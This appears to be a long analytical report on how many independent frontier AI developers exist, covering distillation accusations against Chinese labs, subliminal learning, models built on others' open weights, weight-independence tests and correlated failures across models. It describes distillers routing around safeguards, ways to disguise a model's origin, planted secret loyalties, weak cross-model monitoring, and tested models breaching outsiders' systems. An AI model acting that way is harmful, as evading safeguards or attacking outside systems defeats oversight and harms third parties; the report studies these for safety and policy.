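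The other companies have mostly kept quiet. DeepSeek hadn't publicly answered OpenAI's February allegations when Liu (2026) wrote *Are China's 'AI tigers' cheating?*, and none of the six companies in the September advisory responded to requests for comment. Alibaba didn't reply to China's state-run Global Times either. *Anthropic's 'distillation' claims against Chinese firm lack substance* (Chen and Zhang, 2026) instead quotes Tian Feng, who called the accusation an attempt to "kick away the ladder". Tian used to run a research institute at SenseTime, which Anthropic accused three months later.

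China's Ministry of Commerce said the claims "lack any actual evidence" and that American companies distil Chinese models too. It also argued that Chinese models come out too soon after American ones to be copies, according to CSET's translation of its statement, *Ministry of Commerce Press Spokesperson Answers Reporter’s Question*. K3 appeared on 16 July, five weeks after Fable 5. But a developer can distil older models for months and add the newest one at the end, much as MiniMax did, so the short gap is weak evidence against copying.

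The gap is a bigger problem for Kratsios's claim, which is specifically about Fable. Anthropic's September report says the vast majority of the requests Moonshot relayed in one ten-day period went to Opus models, and it mentions attempts on Fable only in its account of Z.ai. The government may have other information, but it hasn't published any that settles the matter. *AI experts blast US claims of ‘IP theft’ by Moonshot’s Kimi K3* (Shen, 2026) reports that researchers made this objection at the time.

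Outsiders can't see Anthropic's account records, so they can't check its claim about who was behind the accounts, but they can test the models. The Insider's *Белый дом обвинил китайских создателей самой мощной открытой ИИ-модели Kimi K3* reports that Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, found that K3 called itself Claude in a significant share of its answers. This fits the accusation, but it doesn't show whether Moonshot collected Claude's answers deliberately or picked them up from the web.

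### Can tests detect distillation?

*Quantification of Large Language Model Distillation* (2025) tries to measure distillation from such clues. It checks whether models contradict themselves about who made them, and how closely their answers match other models' in style and content. Most well-known models scored high, except Claude, Google's Gemini and ByteDance's Doubao. Base models, which haven't had the later training that makes models helpful and polite, scored higher than finished ones.

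The result for base models suggests that such a test can miss distillation, because later training teaches a model its own name and style, which may hide the traces. A test for identity would also miss it if the developer deleted the word "Claude" from its data before training. The same test could flag a model trained on a lot of chatbot text from the web, even if its developer never queried a rival's model.

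The paper's abstract gives no error rate for either mistake. Calculating one would require many models whose training history is known, some distilled and some not, and frontier developers don't publish their models' training histories. Greenblatt's analysis has the same weakness, since nobody knows how often an undistilled model of K3's size would call itself Claude. These tests justify asking a developer questions, but not removing it from a count.

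### Faults that pass through unrelated data

A student might also acquire traits that nobody can see in its training data. Cloud and colleagues (2025) showed this in *Subliminal Learning*. They told a teacher model to love a certain animal, such as cats, and had it continue lists of random numbers. They removed anything that wasn't a number and trained a student on the rest. When asked for its favourite animal, the student often named the teacher's.

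The effect generally disappeared when the teacher and student came from different base models. Cloud and colleagues offer a mathematical explanation. If two models start from the same weights, a small training step that makes the student imitate the teacher on any data also moves the student's weights towards the teacher's, so the student can pick up the teacher's other traits too. This doesn't follow if the models start from different weights.

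Nief, Fu and colleagues (2026), in *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact*, found that the effect is fragile even when the base model is the same. In one test, a small Qwen model named wolves in 8.9 percent of its answers before training and in 50.4 percent afterwards. But when they removed the standard opening instruction that the model had seen in training, the figure fell to 12.9 percent. The effect vanished when they trained all the model's weights instead of using LoRA, which trains a small add-on and leaves the original weights alone. They worked mainly with small models, so a frontier model could behave differently.

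Moonshot and Anthropic each train their own base models, as far as anyone knows, so Moonshot's Kimi probably wouldn't acquire a secret loyalty by training on Claude's answers about code. The risk is greater when a developer starts with another's open weights and also trains on that developer's outputs, because the teacher and student may then have the same base.

Faults that appear in the answers can pass between any two models. If Claude often writes code with a particular security hole, a student trained on that code will tend to write it too. The teacher's safeguards may not transfer, because a distiller keeps useful answers and has little use for refusals. Anthropic says its safeguards don't transfer to distilled models, and that distillation can improve a student's dangerous abilities even when the exchanges hardly mention them.

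A teacher's owner could also plant faults on purpose. The September advisory suggests that American developers should subtly alter the answers they give to suspected distillers, without telling them. The Next Web worries that ordinary customers would sometimes get worse answers by mistake. Altering answers could also let a company influence a rival's next model without owning a share in the rival. The distiller could check the answers before training, but it wouldn't know what to look for.

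### What happens when access ends

If a developer loses access to a rival's outputs, the model it has already trained on them runs as well as before. The developer loses help with its next model, so it falls further behind gradually, whereas one that relied on the rival to run its model would lose service at once.

Suppose a developer has been keeping pace with the best model, L months behind. Let d be the share of its progress that it would lose without the rival's outputs. If the best model keeps improving at a steady rate, then t months after access ends

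lag = L + d × t

In that time, the leader makes t months of progress and the student makes only (1 − d) × t months. The next table shows the result for a developer that starts six months behind.

| Progress lost without access (d) | Lag after one year | Lag after two years |
|---|---|---|
| 10 percent | 7.2 months | 8.4 months |
| 50 percent | 12 months | 18 months |
| 100 percent | 18 months | 30 months |

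If a developer's progress slows by 10 percent when it loses access to a rival's outputs, it was using them to save time, and it would stay within twelve months of the frontier for five years. If its progress slows by half, it would fall more than twelve months behind after a year. That developer needed the outputs to reach its level, even though it had engineers and a large data centre.

Nobody has published a good estimate of d. EconoTimes' *U.S. Agencies Accuse Six Chinese AI Firms of Model Distillation* (2026) notes that neither the advisory nor Anthropic's figures measure how much Chinese AI owes to distillation. The agencies' phrase "the core" suggests that d is high, while Ball's concession suggests that it is lower. Anthropic said progress at these companies depends "in significant part" on American models, but it was arguing for export controls at the time.

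If each of Alibaba's 151 million exchanges had 2,000 tokens, they would come to about 300 billion tokens, or 2 percent of what Meta used to train Llama 3.1-405B, so a developer still has to pay for its own main training run. But a small amount of good data can make a big difference in later training, and Anthropic says its own experiments produced significant gains from fewer exchanges than these companies collected. Access to a good teacher model isn't enough to catch up, though, since MiniMax had collected 13 million exchanges by February and was almost 13 months behind in September.

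New safeguards may soon provide better evidence of whether the accused companies depend on Claude. EconoTimes reports that, according to early results Anthropic released in October, the safeguards cut the data distillers could collect by 90 to 99 percent. If that reduction lasts and the accused companies fall several more months behind during 2027, they probably needed Claude. But they may get data elsewhere. Z.ai gave up on Fable's cybersecurity skills because of Fable's safeguards and turned to Opus 4.6 and another American company's model. Uren doubts that anything short of a near-total ban would stop the resellers, who serve students and programmers as well as AI companies and can sell their customers' conversations as training data. A shortage of advanced chips could also lengthen the lag, so the cause might be hard to identify.

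### A real rival or only a follower?

The case for counting a student in full is that its teacher doesn't control it. Anthropic can't tell Moonshot what to build, whom to serve or what to publish, and K3 would still work if Anthropic closed tomorrow. A student can also get ahead at some tasks. K3 entered a public ranking of models for building websites in first place, above every closed model on it. For customers who want a lower price, or a government that wants a second model to inspect the first, it hardly matters where K3's skill came from, provided that the two models don't have the same fault.

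This assumes that the student model answers the customer's requests. Anthropic says Moonshot secretly forwarded almost 300,000 customer requests to Claude over ten days and returned Claude's answers as Kimi's, and that DeepSeek did something similar to some users of coding tools. If so, a hospital that paid Moonshot for a backup to Claude might have been getting answers from Claude there too. The hospital could avoid this by running K3's published weights on machines it controls.

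The case against counting such a developer as independent is that it needs access to its rival's models. Anthropic saw no attempts to distil its Mythos 5 model, which it doesn't offer to the public. If a leading developer kept its best model for its own research, as Cotra fears, developers that train on its outputs would lose access just as the gap began to matter most. They may therefore look like close rivals while the leader sells its best models, and fall behind when the leader stops.

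So the accused companies belong in a count of who has a competitive model today. On the September figures, five developers are within six months of the frontier, including Moonshot and Alibaba, and ten are within twelve. To estimate how many could keep up with a leader that had stopped selling, it is safer to start from three and six, which exclude Moonshot, Alibaba, DeepSeek and Z.ai, and to add each of them back if its lag holds steady without American outputs. xAI stays in both counts because there is no evidence that its engineers used Claude for more than help with their code.

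## Is a developer that builds on another's open weights a separate project?

A developer that trains on a rival's answers still has to produce its own weights, but one that downloads published weights and trains them further can skip most of that work. In March 2026 Cursor, an American company that makes a popular coding tool, released Composer 2 and described it as frontier-level. After users spotted references to Kimi, Cursor confirmed that the model had started as Moonshot's open-weight Kimi K2.5, according to eWeek's *Cursor AI Admits Composer 2 Was Built on Moonshot’s Kimi Tech* (2026). A list of coding models would include both products, but it isn't obvious that a count of developers should include both companies.

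### How much can a developer reuse?

A developer can copy a model's architecture, meaning the number of layers and how they connect, without copying its weights. The developer then starts with random weights and does all of the training itself.

A developer can also start from the published weights. In continued pretraining, it continues the main training run on additional data it chooses. Fine-tuning is the same process on a smaller scale, usually with examples of the behaviour the developer wants, and no sharp line separates the two. Merging combines the weights of several models, for example by averaging them or by taking some layers from each. Averaging generally works only for models with a common base, because weights in the same position have different functions in unrelated models.

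| What the developer reuses | What it controls | What it inherits |
|---|---|---|
| Architecture only | The data, the training and every weight | The design and its limits |
| Weights, with continued pretraining | The new data, the later training and what the model refuses | The size, most of the design and much of the general knowledge |
| Weights, with fine-tuning | Style, refusals and some narrow skills | Nearly everything else |
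| Several models' weights, merged | Which models or layers to combine, and in what proportions | A mixture of the parents' skills and faults |

In the last three rows, the developer's model may also inherit a fault or a secret loyalty from the base model, and further training might not remove it.

### Why Epoch AI leaves out fine-tuned versions

Epoch AI counts only Meta's original Llama 3.1-405B in its list of models above 10^25 FLOP, although anyone can download the model, fine-tune it and publish the result. It left out fine-tuned versions because, when it compiled the list, discussions of the EU AI Act suggested that regulators wouldn't treat them separately unless they significantly changed the risks of the base model.

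This reasoning doesn't quite fit a count of developers, because a small firm could make a model much more dangerous without being able to train a new one. A simpler argument for the same practice is that fine-tuning can cost a tiny fraction of the original training run, so counting every version would credit hundreds of small firms with a run that only Meta paid for.

The practice is harder to defend when the second developer does most of the training. Suppose a base model took 5 × 10^24 FLOP to train and another company added 1.5 × 10^25. The added training alone exceeds the European threshold, so it would be odd to treat the company as a mere fine-tuner, even though it did not build the base model.

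### Cursor and Kimi

Cursor may be a real example of this. Its employee Lee Robinson said only about a quarter of the compute behind Composer 2 came from Moonshot's base model, which would mean Cursor used about three times as much as Moonshot. The Decoder's *Cursor quietly built its new coding model* (2026) reports his estimate as a quarter of the pretraining, not of the total compute. For the next version, Composer 2.5, Cursor put its own share of the compute at 85 percent, according to The Decoder's *Cursor's Composer 2.5 matches Opus 4.7 and GPT-5.5 benchmarks*. Both figures come from Cursor, which had an interest in making its contribution look large.

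The *Composer 2 Technical Report* (2026), by Cursor's research team, describes how the company built Composer 2 from Kimi K2.5. Cursor chose that model after testing how well candidates knew programming, how well they predicted Cursor's own code and how efficiently they ran. It continued the pretraining on data that was mostly code. Then it had the model attempt software tasks in simulated Cursor sessions and rewarded good solutions. Cursor also added layers that predict several tokens ahead, which makes the model faster.

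The share of compute is a poor measure of how much Cursor depended on Moonshot. Cursor's training concentrated on code, so most of the model's other knowledge probably came from Kimi. The model also kept Kimi's size of 1.04 trillion parameters, of which 32 billion are active for each token. Cursor thinks closed models of similar ability are probably larger, but it would have needed a different base to train a much larger model.

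However, Cursor may not have needed Moonshot's weights in particular. It also tried its method of extra pretraining on a smaller Qwen model from Alibaba, and the versions that learned more from it did better in later training on software tasks. If the method works as well on large models, Cursor could have switched to another publisher's weights.

Cursor could also keep improving its product without a new base model. Cursor says Composer 2.5 started from the same Kimi weights as Composer 2, yet it scored 79.8 percent on SWE-bench Multilingual, a test of fixing software in several programming languages, up from Composer 2's 73.7 percent.

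Moonshot congratulated Cursor in a statement, reproduced in Willison (2026), which says that Cursor used Kimi through the model host Fireworks AI under an authorised commercial partnership. If Fireworks had dropped Cursor as a customer, Cursor could have run the same weights elsewhere. It has no such protection with OpenAI's closed models, which it also offers to its users. Engadget's *Cursor has been officially Grok-ified* (2026) reports that OpenAI planned to end Cursor's access on 12 November 2026, then extended it that day without giving a new end date.

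Cursor wanted its own base model. When it announced a partnership with SpaceX, it said that a shortage of compute had held back its training. The partnership gave it access to the Colossus data centres. The Decoder's *Cursor announces its own AI model* describes a model that Cursor was training from scratch with ten to twenty times the compute of its earlier ones. In July, Constantin (2026) reported in *SpaceXAI and Cursor's first joint AI model could ship today* that the two companies were about to release a joint model to compete with Anthropic's Opus 4.8 and OpenAI's GPT-5.5. SpaceX completed its purchase of Cursor in August, and Cursor (2026) presented Grok 4.6 as an early example of what the two could build together.

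Cursor found a way to stop depending on Moonshot's weights, but in doing so it became part of SpaceX, an existing frontier developer. A new base model from Cursor would therefore belong to SpaceX and wouldn't add a developer to the count.

### Huawei's disputed model

Cursor admitted where its model came from, but Huawei denies a similar claim. On 30 June 2025 Huawei published Pangu Pro MoE, a model with 72 billion parameters. Four days later an account called HonestAGI posted a paper on GitHub alleging that Huawei had derived it from Alibaba's much smaller Qwen-2.5 14B.

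HonestAGI compared the two models' attention parameters, which help determine how much each token draws on the others. zhangxinyue (2025) reports that the parameters' distributions had a correlation of 0.927, and that Huawei's published code contained a copyright notice from Alibaba's Qwen team. HonestAGI's unnamed author claimed to be a Korean student at the University of Costa Rica. The Decoder reports that the analysis was later deleted from GitHub, though an archived copy survives.

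Huawei's Noah's Ark Lab said that Pangu Pro MoE was not built by further training another manufacturer's model, and that it was the first large-scale model built entirely on Huawei's Ascend chips (Reuters' *Huawei's AI lab denies that one of its Pangu models copied*, 2025). The lab acknowledged using other developers' open-source code and said it had followed the relevant standards (Yicai Global's *Huawei Refutes Plagiarism Accusations Against Pangu LLM*). The South China Morning Post, which Alibaba owns, mentions whistle-blowers in *Huawei defends AI models as home-grown after whistle-blowers raise red flags*.

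The copyright notice is good evidence that Huawei reused some of Alibaba's code, which seems consistent with Huawei's statement. It is weak evidence that Huawei reused the weights, because a developer can borrow the code that defines a model and still train the model from scratch. The correlation is more relevant but hard to interpret, since unrelated models with similar designs and training methods might also have similar distributions. I don't think this evidence settles whether Huawei reused the weights.

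Epoch AI included Huawei among the twelve developers above 10^25 FLOP because of a different model, Pangu Ultra. Huawei's place there therefore doesn't depend directly on whether a developer that builds on another's open weights is a separate project.

### Testing whether two models share an ancestor

A better test would show how likely the observed similarity is for unrelated models. *Independence Tests for Language Models* (Zhu, Ahmed and colleagues, 2025) presents one for models with published weights. Its null hypothesis is that the two models started training from separate sets of random weights. The p-value is the probability of at least as much similarity if that were true, so a very small one is strong evidence of shared descent.

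Under this definition, two models are independent even if their developers used the same data or one developer distilled the other's model. For example, a base model that Moonshot trained from scratch would count as independent of Claude no matter how many of Claude's answers it had learned from.

The test works because the order of the hidden units in a layer is arbitrary. Swapping two units along with all their connections does not change the model's answers. There is therefore no reason to expect unit 17 in one model to resemble unit 17 in an unrelated model. But a fine-tuned model normally keeps its units in the same order as its parent's.

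The simplest version measures how similar the two models' weights are, then shuffles one model's units T times and measures again after each shuffle:

p = (1 + number of shuffled copies at least as similar as the original) / (T + 1)

With 99 shuffles, the smallest possible p-value is 0.01. A faster version needs no shuffling. It pairs each unit in one model with a similar unit in the other, then checks whether the pairs are in the same order, using Spearman's rank correlation:

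r = 1 − 6 × (d₁² + d₂² + … + d_h²) / (h × (h² − 1))

Here h is the number of units, and each d is the difference between a unit's position and its match's. If four units match units 1, 2, 3 and 4 in that order, r is 1. If they match units 3, 1, 4 and 2, r is 0. This version can give extremely small p-values because thousands of units, unlike four, almost certainly couldn't line up by luck. Zhu and colleagues then combine the p-values from all the layers.

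The tests were tried on 21 models with the same architecture as Meta's Llama 7B, whose family relationships were already public. Of the 210 possible pairs, 69 are related, and the tests identified all 69. For Llama 2 and its descendants, the faster version gave p-values below about 10^-307, too small for the computer to represent. For Llama 2 and the original Llama, which Meta trained separately, it gave 0.60 when comparing weights and 0.25 when comparing the units' activity.

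As a further check, Zhu and colleagues trained two models with the same data and design but different random starts. They ran four tests at each of four points in training, and only one of the 16 p-values fell below 0.05, about what we'd expect from chance.

The tests also linked Miqu-70B, a leaked Mistral model, to Meta's Llama 2-70B. They worked on Llemma too, a mathematics model whose developers trained Llama 2 on another 750 billion tokens, equal to 37.5 percent of its original training data. But if Cursor really used three times as much compute as Moonshot, its further training was about eight times as large as Llemma's relative to the base model, so the Llemma result doesn't show that the tests would still work after that much training.

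### Disguised models and hidden weights

Someone who wanted to hide a model's origin could defeat these tests by shuffling its units after fine-tuning, which takes almost no effort and leaves the model's answers unchanged. Changing the architecture also defeats the tests.

Zhu and colleagues therefore designed a more robust test. Many language models have layers in which two sets of weights, called the gate and up projections, feed into the same hidden units. The test matches the two models' units once by their gate activity and once by their up activity, then checks whether the matchings agree. Shuffling the units preserves the model's answers only if both sets of weights are shuffled the same way, so it doesn't hide the agreement.

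This test gave values near zero for every related pair it was tried on, even after individual layers of a descendant were replaced with layers trained from scratch. It also works when the two models differ in size, and it showed which layers of Llama 3.1-8B Meta probably kept when it cut the model down to make Llama 3.2-3B. Huawei and Alibaba have both published the weights of the disputed pair, so outsiders could run the test on them.

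The robust test no longer comes with a mathematical guarantee, and Zhu and colleagues can't rule out that a disguise they haven't thought of would defeat it. None of their tests shows which of two related models came first, or whether both descend from a third.

All of these tests need the weights of both models, so an outsider can't use them to check whether a closed model such as Composer 2 was built on another developer's weights. Comparing the models' answers is less reliable. Zhu and colleagues measured how much pairs of models differ in the probabilities they give to the next token. By this measure, Llama 2 was further from its descendant CodeLlama than from the unrelated original Llama.

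More targeted methods may do better. Jin and colleagues (2024) write questions that separately trained models are likely to answer differently, so matching answers suggest a common origin. Xu and colleagues (2024) have the original developer train a secret response into its model before publishing it, then look for that response in suspected descendants. Neither method requires the suspected descendant's weights, but Zhu and colleagues note that query-based methods like Jin's don't give exact p-values. Xu's method works only if the developer planted a response before release.

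### Many models, few families

A family tree can show how much a count of models overstates the number of separate projects. If we treat each family among the 21 Llama-style models as a single developer, we can calculate the effective number of developers. There are 69 pairs of related models, so the chance that two random draws come from the same family, if the same model can be drawn twice, is (21 + 2 × 69) / 21², or 0.36. The effective number of families is therefore 1 / 0.36, or about 2.8.

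Zhu and colleagues chose these models because their ancestry was known, so 2.8 isn't an estimate for all published models. Their results do show that a long list of models can come from a few training runs. The families also don't always match companies, since Meta's first two Llama models belong to different families and Mistral's Miqu belongs to one of Meta's families.

### When to count a derived developer

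Because a publisher can't take back downloaded weights, a developer with a derived model can count as a separate supplier today if it can run the model on machines the original developer doesn't control.

A developer's own government could still make a foreign open-weight model unusable. Mint's *Chinese AI models powered SpaceX-owned Cursor* describes a November 2026 report by two US House committees that recommended banning Chinese-developed models from federal systems and federal contract work. Cursor told the committees it would explore phasing out Chinese open-weight models because of geopolitical risk.

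In a count of who can build the next frontier model, a developer should be counted separately only if it has trained a competitive base model itself. A company still preparing to do so should be listed as a potential entrant. By this rule, Cursor counted as an additional supplier of coding models in March 2026, but not as an additional frontier developer. A developer that once built on another's weights can still qualify, so Miqu's origin in another developer's model is no reason to exclude Mistral if it now trains its own base models.

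This is arguably too strict, because a company that can choose among several publishers doesn't depend on any one of them. Cursor's success with a Qwen model gives this objection some support. But companies may have few publishers to choose from. The House committees found no competitive American open-weight model at the price and performance customers wanted, and any publisher can keep its next model closed.

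A derived developer would then have to make all its further progress on an old base that was probably already some months behind the best closed models. At the frontier's recent pace, it would need to gain about 14 points a year on the Epoch Capabilities Index from further training alone to avoid falling further behind. Composer 2.5 shows that more training on the same base can help for a while, but Cursor chose to train a new base from scratch once it had access to enough computing power.

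## Do models from different developers fail in the same way?

Two developers can each train a base model from scratch and still produce models that make the same mistakes. Even a small chance of a shared failure matters a great deal to anyone who relies on several developers as backups for one another.

If five developers each have a 10 percent risk of a serious failure and their failures are independent, the chance that all five fail is one in 100,000. If instead a fifth of each developer's risk comes from a single cause that would make all of them fail, that chance rises to about one in 50.

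Reliability engineers call this the beta-factor model. Beta (β) is the share of a component's failures that come from causes common to all the components. For n developers that each fail with probability p,

chance that all fail ≈ β × p + ((1 − β) × p)^n

The first term is the chance of the shared cause, and the second is the chance that n separate failures happen to coincide.

| Developers | No shared cause | β = 1 percent | β = 20 percent |
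|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1 in 100 | 1 in 93 | 1 in 38 |
| 3 | 1 in 1,000 | 1 in 510 | 1 in 49 |
| 5 | 1 in 100,000 | 1 in 990 | 1 in 50 |
| 10 | 1 in 10 billion | 1 in 1,000 | 1 in 50 |

When a shared cause accounts for 20 percent of each developer's risk of failure (β = 20 percent), a fourth or fifth developer adds almost no protection against all of them failing together. The shared cause also lowers the chance that at least one of five developers fails, from 41 percent to 35 percent. It is therefore a problem mainly for people who expect sound models to restrain a corrupted one.

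Nobody has measured β for AI developers. There is good evidence from ordinary software, though, and a growing amount from language models.

### Programs that failed together

Engineers have long hoped to make critical software safer by having separate teams each write a version of a program and letting the versions vote. *An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multi-Version Programming* (Knight and Leveson, 1986) tested whether such versions fail independently. Twenty-seven students at two American universities each wrote a program to decide whether radar reflections came from a hostile missile. Each program had to pass 200 tests before Knight and Leveson ran it on a million random inputs.

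The programs were individually very good, and six never failed. But two or more failed together on 1,255 inputs. If programs with the same individual failure rates had failed independently, this would have happened on about 126 inputs. Eight programs failed on two of the inputs.

The shared faults that Knight and Leveson had analysed each appeared in programs from both universities, so a common teacher doesn't explain them. Four students assumed that comparing the cosines of two angles is equivalent to comparing the angles themselves, which isn't true when a computer rounds numbers. More than one forgot that three points can lie on a straight line in two different orders. The students gave very similar answers when asked which parts of the problem were hardest.

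Knight and Leveson cautioned that they had tested only one small program. They concluded only that voting may help less than the theory predicts, not that it is useless.

In *N-Version Programming with Coding Agents*, Ron, Baudry and Monperrus (2026) repeated the experiment with AI systems in place of the students. They combined five coding tools, 23 models and three programming languages to produce 69 programs, of which 48 passed the 200 tests. These failed together on 429 of a million inputs, compared with about 115 expected if their failures were independent. Even so, letting three programs vote cut the average number of failures from 387 to 131, and 68 percent of the possible trios never failed.

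### The same wrong answers

Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025), in *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, looked for shared mistakes in models' answers on two public leaderboards. For each pair of models, they counted how often the two chose the same wrong answer on multiple-choice questions that both got wrong.

On the first leaderboard, with 349 models and about 12,000 questions, when two models both answered a question wrong, they chose the same wrong answer 42 percent of the time. Picking at random among the wrong answers would have given 13 percent. On the second, with 71 models and about 14,000 questions, they chose the same wrong answer 60 percent of the time, compared with 33 percent for random picks.

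Google's text-unicorn and Palmyra X V3, from the company Writer, gave the same wrong answer to 99.87 percent of the questions both got wrong. Two Llama models from Meta with a known common origin did so less often, at 97 percent. Kim and colleagues knew of no public link between Google's model and Writer's. Such close agreement doesn't prove there is a link, but it is a good reason to ask the companies about one.

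Both leaderboards also showed more accurate models agreeing more often on their errors. Goel, Strüber and colleagues (2025), in *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight*, found the same trend with a different measure:

similarity = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

In the simplest version, two models agree on a question if both are right or both are wrong. Two independent models that each answer 90 percent of questions correctly would agree on 82 percent of them by chance (81 percent both right, 1 percent both wrong). If they actually agree on 91 percent, their similarity is 0.5. Goel and colleagues also account for which wrong answer each model favours and how strongly.

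Researchers sorted 130 models into five groups by accuracy and compared each model with those from other developers in its group. Similarity rose with accuracy. Shared right answers can't explain this, because the similarity measure subtracts the agreement that accuracy alone would produce, and Kim and colleagues looked only at wrong answers.

Models can make more similar errors without failing together more often. Suppose two models each get 30 percent of questions wrong, and the second fails on 40 percent of the questions the first gets wrong. They fail together on 12 percent of all questions. If better versions each get 5 percent wrong but share 80 percent of their errors, they fail together on 4 percent. The pair is then safer overall, but the second model is less useful as a backup when the first fails.

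### Similar models or hard questions?

Models might also fail together simply because some questions are hard. Suppose two models take a test and never miss the easiest 80 percent of the questions, but each has an independent 50 percent chance of failing each of the rest. Each model gets 10 percent of the test wrong. They fail together on 5 percent of it, five times the 1 percent we'd expect from their overall accuracy, even though one model's failure on a hard question doesn't make the other's more likely.

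Goel and colleagues found similarity only slightly higher on harder questions. Jo, Garg and Raghavan (2026), in *The Subjectivity of Monoculture*, reached a different conclusion after reanalysing the two leaderboards Kim and colleagues had used. When they applied a statistical model that estimates each question's difficulty, much of the excess correlation disappeared, and for some pairs it became slightly negative.

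Their second experiment complicates this result. When they analysed only OpenAI's models, the models seemed almost unrelated, because the calculation attributed mistakes they all made to the difficulty of the questions. As Jo and colleagues added other companies' models, some of which got those questions right, the correlation among OpenAI's models reappeared. If every frontier model had the same blind spot, this method would attribute the resulting mistakes to difficulty too. They say they can't tell which explanation is right for the second leaderboard.

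For a hospital that wants a second opinion, it makes little difference why models make the same mistakes. If every model gives the same wrong dose, the patient is in the same danger whether the cause is similar data and methods or a hard question. Knight and Leveson took the same view of their programs. The cause matters more to someone deciding whether to fund another developer. If the errors come from similar data and methods, a laboratory that works differently could add a lot of protection, but it might add much less if the questions are hard for any model.

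### How much does changing developer help?

On test questions, two models from different developers don't seem much more independent than two from the same developer. Kim and colleagues found that, after adjusting for accuracy and some other features, sharing a developer raised agreement on errors by about 7 percentage points on the first leaderboard and 2 on the second.

*When Does Combining Language Models Help?* (Chen, 2026) measured the correlation between models' errors on a scale where 0 means unrelated and 1 means identical. On a mix of general tests, pairs of models from the same family averaged 0.53 and pairs from different families averaged 0.46. On a harder test, the figures were 0.40 and 0.38.

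Correlation can be converted into an effective number of models. If N equally accurate models make estimates whose errors all have the same correlation r, averaging them reduces the random error as much as averaging this many independent estimates would:

effective number = N / (1 + (N − 1) × r)

According to *Shared Item-Level Error Limits the Aggregation of Small Language Models* (2026), the errors of different small models had a correlation of 0.59 on rough numerical estimates. Estimates from thirty different models are therefore worth only 1.65 independent ones, and adding more models would never raise that above 1.7. Repeated estimates from one model are worth even less, because their errors had a correlation of 0.91.

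For better-known models, *The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026) reports an average correlation of 0.77 between the forecasting errors of GPT-4o, Claude and Gemini on 568 questions. By the same formula, the three are equivalent to about 1.2 independent forecasters. The paper cites an estimate from earlier research that the correlation between human forecasters is typically 0.1 to 0.3. The comparison probably exaggerates the difference, because some events surprise everyone. Two perfect forecasters who both gave an event a 70 percent chance would make the same error if it didn't happen.

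Mixing models still has some value for writing code. *A Systematic Methodology for Evaluating Failure Independence in LLM-Generated Code* (Nogueira, Pattabiraman and colleagues, 2026) tested twelve models on 224 programming problems. Voting among five programs raised the share of problems solved from 88 percent to 91 percent, which was 44 percent of the improvement that independent failures would have allowed. Groups of programs from a single model achieved less than 30 percent of that improvement.

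Pairwise correlations don't determine how often a whole group of models fails together. Suppose three models each fail half the time, and every pair is independent. If the three are mutually independent, they all fail together an eighth of the time. But if the third fails exactly when the first two agree (both right or both wrong), every pair is still independent, and all three fail together a quarter of the time.

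Chen found that all 67 models in his largest sample, which came from 21 providers and included GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.8, failed the same 5.2 percent of a set of mathematics problems, more than the 2.3 percent predicted from pairwise correlations. The result is based on only 17 problems, and a mistake in the answer key would also look like a failure by every model.

### Can one model catch another's mistakes?

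A government that uses one company's models to monitor another's needs the monitor to notice what the first model gets wrong. Goel and colleagues tested something similar by having nine models judge other models' answers without seeing the correct ones. They found that judges gave higher scores to models whose mistakes resembled their own, even after adjusting for accuracy. For example, one of Alibaba's Qwen models judged a smaller Qwen model to be right 71 percent of the time and a Llama model 67 percent, although the Llama model was more accurate on the multiple-choice version of the test, scoring 51 percent to the smaller Qwen's 41.

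Majority voting among models has the same weakness. In *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026), models that got a question wrong chose the same wrong answer 87 percent of the time. A majority vote of 15 models was right on 84.3 percent of the questions, while the best single model was right on 90.5 percent.

Yet on 98.4 percent of the questions, at least one of the 15 was right, even though the vote often picked a wrong answer. Having several developers may therefore offer more protection when a person can check an objection than when the majority decides. If one model points out a security hole, an engineer can look for it even if the other models missed it.

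### Similar ideas

Models also give similar answers when there is no right one. Jiang, Chai and colleagues (2025), in *Artificial Hivemind*, gave 25 models 100 open-ended requests, such as writing a metaphor about time, and collected 50 answers to each request from each model. They measured similarity with software that represents a text's meaning as a list of numbers, then compared how close the lists were. Two models' answers to the same request were on average 71 to 82 percent similar, compared with 10 to 20 percent for answers paired at random from the whole collection.

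That comparison is too easy, because two answers about time will resemble each other more than an answer about time resembles one about phone cases. *How Strong Is the Evidence for the Artificial Hivemind?* (Schaeffer, Miranda and colleagues, 2026) instead compared answers to the same request that expressed different ideas. Half of these pairs had a similarity above about 70 percent, and 20 to 32 percent had one above 80 percent. Jiang and colleagues' pairs passed 80 percent two to three times as often, so some convergence remains.

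Schaeffer and colleagues also asked 15 newer models from Google, Anthropic and OpenAI for metaphors about time, and 80.5 percent of the answers compared it to a river. Neither team collected answers from people, who might also compare time to a river. Similar metaphors are also weak evidence that models would fail together at something dangerous.

### One tester, four developers

Models from different developers can also fail in the same way because of something outside the models. Irregular's faulty test environment gave models from OpenAI, Anthropic, Meta and Google internet access, and they reached outsiders' systems.

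According to The Indian Express' *How do you safely test 'superhuman' AI models?*, Irregular runs such a test by asking a model to break into a target and telling it that the environment is safe and that it should do whatever is necessary.

Irregular has about 45 employees and has raised roughly $80 million, which is less than the daily rent Anthropic agreed to pay SpaceX from December. It would be near the bottom of a list of ties ranked by money, yet its mistake affected four frontier developers. One of its investors, Sequoia Capital, also backs OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI, but there is no sign that Sequoia was involved in the mistake.

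Irregular's chief executive, Dan Lahav, said the models made matters worse by acting in powerful and unexpected ways. The breaches are weak evidence that the four developers' models share a tendency to attack outsiders, because Irregular had told the models to hack something and only a tiny fraction of its tests led to a breach.

Developers can remove this cause fairly easily by checking the internet connection themselves or by hiring different testers. A blind spot that comes from training on the same web pages would be much harder to remove.

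### Shared errors and shared goals

None of these studies measured whether models from different developers have the same goals. Two models can choose the same wrong answer to a chemistry question while only one has a secret loyalty, and someone could plant that loyalty without changing the model's test scores. Conversely, two models that share few factual errors might both learn to deceive their users because their developers rewarded them in the same flawed way, or because one learned from the other's outputs.

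A correlation of 0.77 between forecasting errors therefore can't be used as β for misalignment. It is better evidence about whether one model would detect another's mistakes, although monitoring for sabotage is a different task from answering exam questions.

Testing can't easily rule out a rare joint failure either. To show with 95 percent confidence that one happens less than once in 100,000 trials, we would need about 300,000 independent trials without one. Knight and Leveson could run a million tests in a summer, but only about ten developers are near the frontier, and each has existed for a few years. Butler and Finelli argued in *The Infeasibility of Experimental Quantification of Life-Critical Software Reliability* that experiments can't justify assuming independence even for ordinary software when it has to be extremely reliable.

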